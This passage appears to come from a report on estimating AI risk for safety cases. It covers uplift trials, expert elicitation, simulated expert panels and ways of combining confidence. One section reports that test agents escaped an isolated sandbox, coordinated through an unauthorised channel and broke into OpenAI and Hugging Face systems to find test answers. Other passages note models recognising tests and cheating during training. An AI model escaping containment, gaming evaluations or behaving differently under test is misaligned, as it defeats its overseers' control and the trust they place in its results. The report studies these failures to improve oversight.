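Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

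Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the main results, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, although the interval also includes the possibility of no benefit.

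Hong and colleagues think written tests may overstate how useful a model is to beginners. Experts usually write the questions, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. About 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people how to handle equipment.

A developer who used benchmark scores as a direct measure of uplift would probably have overestimated the danger from these participants. That error is on the safe side, but the trial does not set an upper limit for other people. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since later models and better tools may help more. Participants even received two new models before the trial ended. In other respects the trial was easier than a real project, because the researchers supplied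 the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

### The failure of isolation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it ran them without many of the safeguards its customers' systems have. It relied instead on an environment it described as "highly isolated", with network access limited to an internal service for installing software. It also intended most agents to work separately.

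Both forms of isolation failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents reached the internet, exchanged information through an unauthorised channel, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's systems, mostly to look for answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the channel. An analyst who counted these as 1,200 independent tests would have been badly wrong, because one agent's discovery changed what the others could do, and the shared software service was a common cause of failure in many sandboxes.

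OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, but those tests could not rule out unknown flaws, and the agents found several. Whether the isolation would hold also depended on the hacking ability that OpenAI was measuring, so the assumption that it would hold was weakest for the models best at hacking.

Some evidence against the assumption was already available. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using the channel and others reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing. OpenAI had closed a route it knew about, but the agents kept looking for others and had regained internet access by 8 July.

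The dates also bear on the hypothetical seven-day claim, which allows one day for detection. Agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened came on 19 July, eight days later and three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, had not been running on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made that assessment after studying the incident. An unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be a harder and more informative test.

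The independent evidence leaves out the earlier warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models broke into real systems during tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A developer who relies on isolation therefore needs a separate argument that it will hold, and that argument should treat the model's own hacking ability as a possible defeater.

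### Evidence that could stand in for a theory

Without a theory, a developer can look for results that hold across generations of models. These mainly help with *future model updates*. If a safeguard has worked on three successive models, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, that it will work on the fourth, provided that the new model is like the old ones. This estimate is based on only three models, even if the developer ran thousands of tests on each. A developer can check the pattern by forecasting the next model's results before testing it.

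A change in training can break such a pattern. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a single training run that contributed to the model in the Hugging Face incident. Some stable trends are also unfavourable. If newer models keep getting better at recognising tests, a developer should expect the next one to be better still and give less weight to its good behaviour in tests.

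Evidence from a model's internals is most useful for assessing *ordinary use*, the condition that a test cannot reproduce if the model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made it behave in a test as it did with real users. The method can therefore work when researchers know which difference to look for, as they did here because they had trained it into the model. Whether it would reveal a difference nobody suspected is less clear. Outside evaluators also cannot use it on most commercial models, because they can reach those models only through the developer's service. Evidence from a model's internals is also little help in predicting how skilled next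 year's attackers will be.

Evaluators can learn about *new users, tools and safeguards* by deliberately changing them and measuring the effect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it. The same model's rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions, so a result from one setting can be wrong by a factor of 100 in another. Wording alone can also change a result. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an AISI study in which a measure of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was a question.

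It is hard to know what to vary. In OpenAI's test, none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised channel. An evaluator who varied the prompts and tools but gave the models only solvable tasks might have missed the behaviour. Realistic conditions are also hard to create. Li and colleagues took real conversations, replaced up to the last nine messages with new ones from the model under test, and found that the original model's style still affected the scores. Some tasks, such as a competitive benchmark, have no real-use version for comparison.

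Operating records come from real use, so they avoid much of this problem. They are the best evidence about how customers behave and about failures that happen fairly often. They can also reveal attacks that no evaluator had imagined, if someone examines them. This can fail inside a company, as it did in the July incident. One team had seen the agents' channel in May, but the leaders who responded to the outage did not know about it or understand its significance. METR wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts and be able to interview staff, because a developer's summary may leave out such details.

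Records are weaker evidence about rare events, for the same reasons that limit any failure-free test, and an update can make older records less relevant. Records also provide little evidence about attackers who have not yet gained access. A year of uneventful use by vetted customers does not show what a criminal group could do with a stolen password, so the developer still has to ask people who know how such groups work.

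## Obtaining and checking expert estimates

Investigators who have traced hidden intrusions may have a good idea of how long a criminal group could go unnoticed, but they seldom express it as a probability. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from experts and combining them. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* warns that expert judgements are prone to bias and recommends structured procedures to reduce it. If an analyst asks for estimates informally in a meeting, people may interpret the question slightly differently, and the first or most senior speaker may pull the others towards one figure.

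### From a question to a recorded estimate

The analyst first chooses the experts. For the seven-day claim, a panel might include people who respond to intrusions, people who study criminal groups, and engineers who run the developer's monitoring. The engineers know the monitoring best, but they work for the company that wants the claim to hold, so the panel also needs outsiders.

The analyst then defines a quantity that someone could in principle observe. No observation could settle the question "How good is the monitoring?" A better question would be:

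> A criminal group uses version 3 of the model in a new kind of attack on a business in 2027. How many hours pass between the group's first unauthorised access and the developer's first recorded alert about the attack?

An observer with complete records could calculate the answer, even if nobody ever learns it. The question should also specify the group's skill and the safeguards in force, because otherwise one expert may picture a few amateurs while another pictures government hackers.

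Every expert receives the same evidence, such as detection times for past attacks and the results of mock attacks. Murray and colleagues also give experts simple calibration exercises. Experts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so a calibrated expert's 90% ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten.

The IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") organises the remaining steps. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) presents it as a way to make the use of experts in ecology and conservation more rigorous. The experts clarify the question, give private estimates, see how these compare with the others' and discuss them with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts do not have to agree. They then give second private estimates, which the analyst combines. The protocol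 adapts the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see an anonymous summary of the group's answers after each one.

For each quantity, the experts answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

An expert estimating detection time might give a lowest value of 4 hours, a highest of 120 hours, a best guess of 24 hours, and 90% confidence that the range contains the true value. Another expert could give the same range with only 60% confidence, leaving a 40% chance that the true value lies outside it. The analyst has to allow for this difference before comparing or combining the ranges.

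The best guess can also mislead. Experts tend to report the most likely value, which may be far below the average when long delays are possible. The analyst can fit a distribution to the four answers and use that instead. One common choice is the PERT distribution, whose mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6,

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. A PERT distribution from 1 to 240 hours with its peak at 24 fits the expert's answers closely. Its mean is about 56 hours, and it gives only a 23% chance of detection within a day. An expert whose best guess is exactly one day may therefore think that the one-day detection claim is probably false.

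Experts also record their reasons. A reviewer can then see whether an estimate depends on evidence that has since changed, or whether the expert misunderstood the question.

### How the choice of average changes the result

Suppose three experts estimate the probability that a model will enable an attack causing more than $1 billion of damage within a year. They answer one in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is

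(0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001)/3 = 0.037, or 3.7%.

The geometric mean multiplies the estimates and takes the cube root:

(0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001)^(1/3) = 0.01, or 1%.

If the safety claim allows a probability of at most 1%, the same expert estimates meet that limit when combined with the geometric mean but exceed it when combined with the arithmetic mean.

The arithmetic mean is right if the decision-maker thinks one of the three experts is correct but has no idea which. The geometric mean suits experts whose estimates are noisy readings of the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The geometric means for "attack" and "no attack" do not add up to 1, so analysts often take the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives 1.03% in this example.

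The arithmetic and geometric means are also sensitive to different outliers. If the most optimistic expert lowers an estimate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the arithmetic mean stays at about 3.7%, but the geometric mean falls to about 0.2%. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other estimates. High estimates have the greatest effect on the arithmetic mean, as they did when the Yucca Mountain team averaged its volcanologists' distributions.

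For moderate probabilities, the choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean makes little difference. Estimates of 45%, 35% and 27% have an arithmetic mean of 35.7% and a geometric mean of 34.9%. For a rare and severe harm, however, a developer should choose the method before seeing the estimates and report both results. The arithmetic mean is the safer default for a claim that a risk is below a limit, because it is never lower than the geometric mean and one very low estimate cannot by itself bring it close to zero.

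### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

An equally weighted average of expert estimates gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Cooke's classical model tries to correct this with *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the method in detail.

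For each seed question, an expert usually gives three values: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. With 20 questions, a calibrated expert would on average have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bins. The analyst measures how far the actual counts depart from this pattern:

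T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ),

where N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true answers in bin k and pₖ is the expected share. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a calibrated expert would get a value of T at least this large by chance.

| True answers in the four bins | Outside the expert's 90% ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 1 |
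| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 of 20 | 0.006 |

The analyst multiplies this calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and weights each expert in proportion to the product. Suppose the expert with eight misses, whose calibration score is 0.006, gave much narrower ranges and had twice the information score of the expert with two misses, whose calibration score is 1. The overconfident expert's weight would still be only 2 × 0.006/1, or 1.2%, of the other expert's. Narrow ranges therefore cannot make up for so many misses. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

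If an analyst gives the three experts in the earlier example weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the combined probability falls between the two equal-weight results:

| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 3.7% |
| Arithmetic mean, weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 | 1.8% |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 1.0% |

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) summarises a large comparison that offers some support for performance weights. Across 45 experiments, Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights and with using only the best expert. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 experiments and highest of the three in 27. But Cooke and Goossens scored the methods with the same formula, the product of calibration and information, and the same seed questions that set the performance weights.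 A fairer test would set the weights with some seed questions and score the panel on others.

In a separate experiment, teachers at a training institution were better calibrated and more informative than their students on technical questions, which is modest evidence that the scores measure expertise.

Critics also doubt that a short list of questions can rank experts reliably. Bolger and Rowe, whose argument appears in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), consider ten seed questions too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Others object that the weights depend on which questions the analyst chooses, and that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, under which experts do best by reporting exactly what they believe.

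Calleo identifies another problem, which earlier critics had largely overlooked. The calibration score treats the seed questions as independent, but analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. If five questions concern ransom payments in five countries, a single unexpected police operation that cuts payments everywhere may cause a well-calibrated expert to miss all five. In simulations, the usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo estimates that in three real social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

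The effect on the weights can be large. If the 20 questions in the example were equivalent to only 12 independent ones, the score of the expert with eight misses would rise from 0.006 to about 0.06. Asking more questions of the same kind helps only up to a point. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 in this sense, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions.

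Good seed questions about AI risk are scarce, because few past cases resemble the ones analysts care about, and many of those few share a cause. Analysts can still use seed questions to spot an expert whose ranges are far too narrow. If weighting experts by their performance on the seed questions leads to a different decision than weighting them equally, analysts should examine the questions as closely as the experts.

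### What SaferAI asked its experts

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has used elicitation to link test scores to real attacks. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) looked at one step of an attack on a large company. They asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware, given that it had got in by sending deceptive emails.

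The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that task but no harder one. The researchers told them that professional forecasters had put the group's chance without AI at 25%.

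SaferAI invited 20 people, and seven answered every question. Two of the seven had misunderstood what they were estimating, leaving five complete sets of answers. The experts had 15 minutes for each task, including the discussion. They put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

Some experts changed their estimates after discussion. One lowered an estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%, which may have corrected a misunderstanding. On the fourth task, another moved from 40% to 55% in a group whose other members had answered 55% and 60%. That expert may have heard a good argument or simply followed the group, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers.

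The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development is messier than a self-contained exercise and that few criminals know how to use a model well. On the third task, the groups' final estimates averaged 39% and 30%, but by then the groups had only three and two members. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more exercises of this kind would not settle the disagreement. They suggest measuring more directly how much a model helps people.

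Some of the apparent effect of AI may also come from the procedure. The experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said they felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. Others asked how well defended the company was or how long the criminals had, which the scenario didn't specify.

In a later and larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by states. They linked each factor in the models, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, to tasks from Cybench or from BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities.

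The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one of the nine models, in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom. This model had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so every expert made 50 estimates of four numbers each, then repeated them after a discussion. The researchers estimated the time needed at weeks or months. For the other eight models, they used simulated experts, copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 given descriptions of five different specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

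The human experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Their probability estimates varied less, perhaps only because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people who take disagreement seriously might. The correlation for each expert ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the starting value without it, and another expert gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

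The main results of the nine models were:

- the best AI of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing;
- an AI able to solve every benchmark task would raise the damage well above that level;
- the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage per attack all contributed, and none was the main cause across the scenarios;
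- AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransom attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead or slow down attackers. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the starting data. This lowered the average by removing the chance of very large values, so part of the fall comes from the method.

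Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They defined the state of the art, as of October 2025, as solving 55% of Cybench's tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench's. An attacker with access to a model like GPT-6 Cyber would probably be closer to their hypothetical case of an AI that solves every task, and the human experts were least certain about that case.

### Panels of simulated experts

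A Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, about as long as some AI models remain the newest. Researchers have therefore tried replacing the experts with language models. Barrett and colleagues built a panel of 50 simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The simulated experts gave a probability in each round and saw a summary of everyone's answers in the next. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

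Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All had known outcomes and first appeared after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters. Barrett and colleagues think the test was unfair to the panel, because the human forecasts were sometimes more than six months more recent, so the forecasters could use later news.

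However, a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If 35 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus, which can also improve calibration without more knowledge. A reviewer would also want a score that rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones.

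Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber safety case. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the concern that developers have little incentive to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, the possibility that models scheme and get around their training. The standard deviations were between 4 and 7 percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues present as a sign of consistency.

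That consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated experts saw one another's answers and the process was designed to stop once they agreed to within 10 points. The questions also lack observable outcomes. For example, nobody could later check whether 71% was a good estimate for the defeater "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", because it leaves open which risks, by how much and when.

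Agreement between runs of one model shows that the procedure is repeatable. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is repeatable as well. All 50 simulated experts learned from the same data, so they are likely to share the same mistakes. If the errors of n estimates have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth roughly

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With 50 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Adding another 50 would hardly change the figure. Changing the model's settings or roles can spread the answers out, but it does not give the panel any new information.

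In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran a more demanding test. They showed panels of five simulated experts the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with one score hidden at a time, and asked the panels to estimate the hidden score. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 simulating the experts, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Estimating each hidden score as the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

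The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated. This is a serious weakness for a safety case, because an upper limit on risk depends on the range.

Most of the panels' accuracy came from knowing which agents they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of agents and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. On one of those two, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the others, so the panel had to extrapolate beyond the scores it had seen. Developers often have to extrapolate in the same way when they assess their newest model.

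Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated experts to repeat three studies that had used human experts, and got similar answers for most quantities. In the SaferAI ransom study, they traced one systematic gap between the two sets of answers to an unclear question, and removed it by rewording the question and rerunning the simulated panel. Doing the same with a human panel would have taken weeks. Simulated experts may therefore be most useful for testing a questionnaire before human experts answer it.

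In SaferAI's own comparison, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and in some places the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times as high. Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated results may be systematically too low. If so, the error affects the eight scenarios that had no human panel and makes the systems look safer than they are.

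Using AI to judge AI risk can also be circular. In the SaferAI study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on Cybench set the current level of ability, and the same model then estimated how much an AI at that level would help attackers. If it misunderstands what such models can do, nothing in the calculation corrects the mistake. The circularity is worse for the estimate that models have a 19% chance of scheming, because a developer who doubts a model's honesty cannot resolve that doubt by asking the same model or a similar one trained in the same way.

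An estimate from a language model is less circular when it can be checked against something outside the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's method to a group of language models and finds that seed questions can identify the unreliable ones. A developer could do the same with models from several companies, leaving out the model under assessment. The models would still share much of their training data, so human experts should estimate the quantities that matter most to the result.

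### From checkable forecasts to rare harms

Checks against outcomes are harder to find for forecasts about AI. The clearest one in biology comes from the laboratory trial with 153 beginners. Experts and forecasters expected a success rate about five times the actual rate in the AI group and nearly twice the actual rate in the internet group.

The forecasters may have done better on how much AI would help. Their forecasts implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. The measured ratio was lower, but the trial was too small to rule out 2.25. Their clearer mistake was about how hard the work is for a beginner. Cyber experts could make the same mistake about the 25% starting probability in SaferAI's pilot, and the error would carry through to every later estimate. The error in the biology trial exaggerated the danger, but the next one could understate it.

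A good record of predicting benchmark scores would not remove this problem. Someone with such a record knows how fast AI is improving, but may know little about how criminals work or how long a company takes to notice them. Lorenz and Fritz also distinguish forecasts of events, which can be compared with outcomes, from estimates of the chance that an attacker with given skills defeats a given target, which is a rate under stated assumptions. A single attack could succeed whether that rate is 5% or 50%, so its success would not settle which estimate is right.

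Forecasts of rare harms are even harder to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 unrelated events a probability of one in 1,000. The chance that none of them happens is 37% if the forecaster is right and 90% if the true probability is one in 10,000. The 3/n limit for failure-free tests also applies, so after 1,000 such forecasts without an event, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about three in 1,000. Supporting estimates of one in a million in the same way would take about three million forecasts without an event.

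An expert who is calibrated on events with probabilities between 10% and 90% has shown very little about their ability to estimate probabilities near one in a million. The two tasks require different knowledge. For common events, an expert can start from how often similar things have happened and learn from frequent mistakes. For a catastrophe with no precedent, the expert has to imagine how it could happen, and any route the expert misses makes the estimate too low.

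Poor performance on short-term seed questions is a stronger reason to remove an expert from a panel than good performance is to trust one. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time for ordinary intrusions, there is little reason to trust their range for a new kind of attack.

Analysts can narrow the gap by asking about more frequent events that form part of the rare harm. A billion-dollar attack requires someone to get in, avoid detection and spread to many victims, and each of these happens separately every year. A panel could estimate how long detection will take in the developer's next ten mock attacks, see the results within months and revise its ranges. To estimate detection times for a real attacker, the panel would still have to judge how much harder that attacker is to detect, but it would have a recent record of its own errors to draw on.

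## Combining the estimates into an overall probability

Experts can estimate how long a developer would take to detect a new kind of attack, or how likely its executives are to shut a model down. The analyst then has to combine these estimates, because the safety claim depends on all of them. The overall probability depends on whether the claim requires every part of the safety case to hold or only one, and on whether the parts tend to fail at the same time.

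### Claims that must all be true

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases. It includes two rules for working out confidence in a claim from confidence in the parts that support it.

The product rule multiplies an assessor's confidence in each part of a claim. If the claim needs three parts to be true and the assessor has 90% confidence in each, confidence in the claim is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. This is correct if the parts are independent, meaning that finding one false would not change the assessor's confidence in the others.

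The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence:

confidence in the claim ≥ 1 − (doubt₁ + doubt₂ + … + doubtₙ).

For the same three parts, this gives 1 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.70. The true figure cannot be lower. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways the world could be, and each part is false in ten of them. If no two parts are false in the same world, 30 worlds have a false part and everything is true in the other 70. Any overlap leaves fewer worlds with a false part, so confidence rises, reaching 90% if all three parts are false in the same ten worlds. One minus the sum of the doubts is therefore a lower bound on confidence, however the parts depend on each other. Barrett and colleagues write that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent, but it is exact only when no two of them can occur together.

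Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to the seven-day claim. They counted seven components: the three main claims about detection, revision and shutdown; a side-claim about the evidence for each; and a side-claim that the three steps add up to seven days. For illustration, they gave the main claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. These multiply to 0.43, and doubts about the side-claims reduce the product to about 0.2. The doubts add up to more than 1, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives an uninformative lower bound of zero.

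They then calculated the confidence needed in each component for 95% confidence overall. If the assessor has the same confidence p in all seven, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 0.9927. The sum-of-doubts rule requires 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p is 0.9929. Either way, the assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in every component.

A well-calibrated assessor who is 99.3% confident in each such component is wrong about one in 140. By the 3/n limit, showing that an assessor is this reliable would require checking about 410 similar judgements without finding a false one. The earlier example's interval for a prompt shutdown order, 50% to 95%, is far below the required 99.3%. The seven components are also a small part of the template. If a full safety case had 70 components that all had to be true, each would need a probability of about 99.93%.

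### Bloomfield and Rushby's reservations

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that no single number can express confidence in a safety case. It recommends that assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, and find and resolve any defeaters. They can then calculate a probability, mainly for less critical systems or for the doubts that remain. Barrett and colleagues add that while a defeater is unresolved, any probability for the claims above it is meaningless.

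In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that they "no longer recommend" either rule for general use. Confidence falls at every level of the argument, so the figure for the top-level claim is always very low and hardly depends on how the argument works. A developer can even lower the figure by being thorough. If an assessor has 90% confidence in one vague claim and the developer replaces it with five precise claims at 97% each, the product is only 86%. Assurance 2.0 let assessors raise the result to allow for this, but the size of the increase was a matter of opinion.

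*Assurance 2.0* (2020) described the sum of doubts as "often highly conservative" and suggested that 15 to 25 claims, each with "high" confidence, might together justify only "medium" confidence.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method, the way to combine confidence in the parts of a claim depends on why the claim was divided. The parts may cover different circumstances, or they may address the same circumstance in different ways, in which case confidence can rise as they combine. For example, if two tests each have a 10% chance of missing a fault, and they miss it independently, the chance that both miss it is 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the older rules for some kinds of argument. The steps of the seven-day claim follow one another, so multiplying is reasonable there, although it ignores the chance that a very quick shutdown makes up for slow detection.

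Some safety researchers doubt that anyone should calculate confidence at all. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods and found cases in which a method gives an implausible answer. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that numbers can mislead. Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers were worried about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made too little allowance for unknowns. Words can also mislead, as when officials understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

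A developer can also put the probability inside the claim. For example, assessors might be 99% confident that monitoring detects at least 60% of novel attacks within a day, if the developer has run enough realistic mock attacks, but few could be that confident that it detects all of them. The other 40% then becomes part of the stated risk, and the analyst has to calculate how much harm those attacks could do.

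### Safeguards that back each other up

A developer may have several safeguards, any one of which can stop an attack. Suppose vetting fails to keep out 10% of attackers, a filter misses 5% of harmful requests, and monitoring with an automatic cut-off fails 20% of the time. The attack succeeds only if all three fail. If they fail independently, the probability is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001.

Now suppose that in 2% of attacks, a common cause makes all three fail. The probability becomes

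0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021,

or about 2%, which is 20 times higher. The answer is still about 2% if the three original failure rates already include the common cause. If the analyst knows only those three rates and nothing about how the failures are related, the worst case is 0.05. All three safeguards cannot fail together more often than the best one fails by itself.

Making each safeguard more reliable hardly lowers the overall risk if the common cause remains. Halving all three failure rates reduces the probability that all three fail independently from 0.1% to 0.0125%, but the total probability of failure stays at about 2%. The developer would do better to find out what could make all three fail together, and to choose safeguards that work in different ways.

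Unobserved conditions are a likely common cause of safeguard failures. Developers design and adjust every safeguard for the conditions they know about. In those conditions, each safeguard works fairly well, and its remaining failures may have little to do with the others'. But a new condition can fall outside the range that all of them were designed for. For instance, a criminal with a stolen password gets past the vetting, and the filter and monitoring may also treat the criminal as a trusted customer. If the developer built the filter and the monitor from the same language model, one new way of disguising a request could get past both.

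Testing the safeguards together does not solve this problem if the tests include only known attacks. Evaluators might run 10,000 such attacks, see all three safeguards fail in about ten of them, and conclude, correctly for those attacks, that the failures are independent. They would still have to get the 2% for a common cause from judgement, or from a test that deliberately creates the new condition.

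People and budgets can also be common causes of failure. Barrett and colleagues note that the same team may have to detect attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline. If that team is understaffed, all three steps will be slow.

If claims that must all be true share common causes of failure, assuming independence makes confidence in them too low, because failures that occur together leave more cases in which every claim holds. The same assumption makes the estimated risk too low for safeguards that back each other up, and this error can be much larger. In the examples, dependence could raise confidence in the three claims from 73% to at most 90%, but it could raise the probability that all three safeguards fail by a factor of 50.

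### Monte Carlo sampling and Bayesian networks

Experts usually give ranges, so the analyst has to carry the uncertainty through the calculation. One way is Monte Carlo sampling, which DOE uses for WIPP and which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The analyst can then calculate the average result, or the share of draws in which the risk exceeds a limit.

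The experts have to supply a distribution for every input, and someone has to decide which inputs are correlated. Murray and colleagues draw all the values in a single run from the same expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.1 for each of three steps in an attack, and another gives 0.5 for each. If each run uses one expert, the average probability that all three steps succeed is (0.001 + 0.125)/2 = 0.063. If the computer chose an expert separately for each step, the average would be 0.3³ = 0.027.

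Murray and colleagues' model also does not connect the number of attackers with the probability of success, although more criminals would probably attempt an attack that was more likely to succeed. Their ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not how much individual attacks vary. They expect this to understate the risk when a few extreme attacks cause most of the damage, and suggest modelling those attacks separately.

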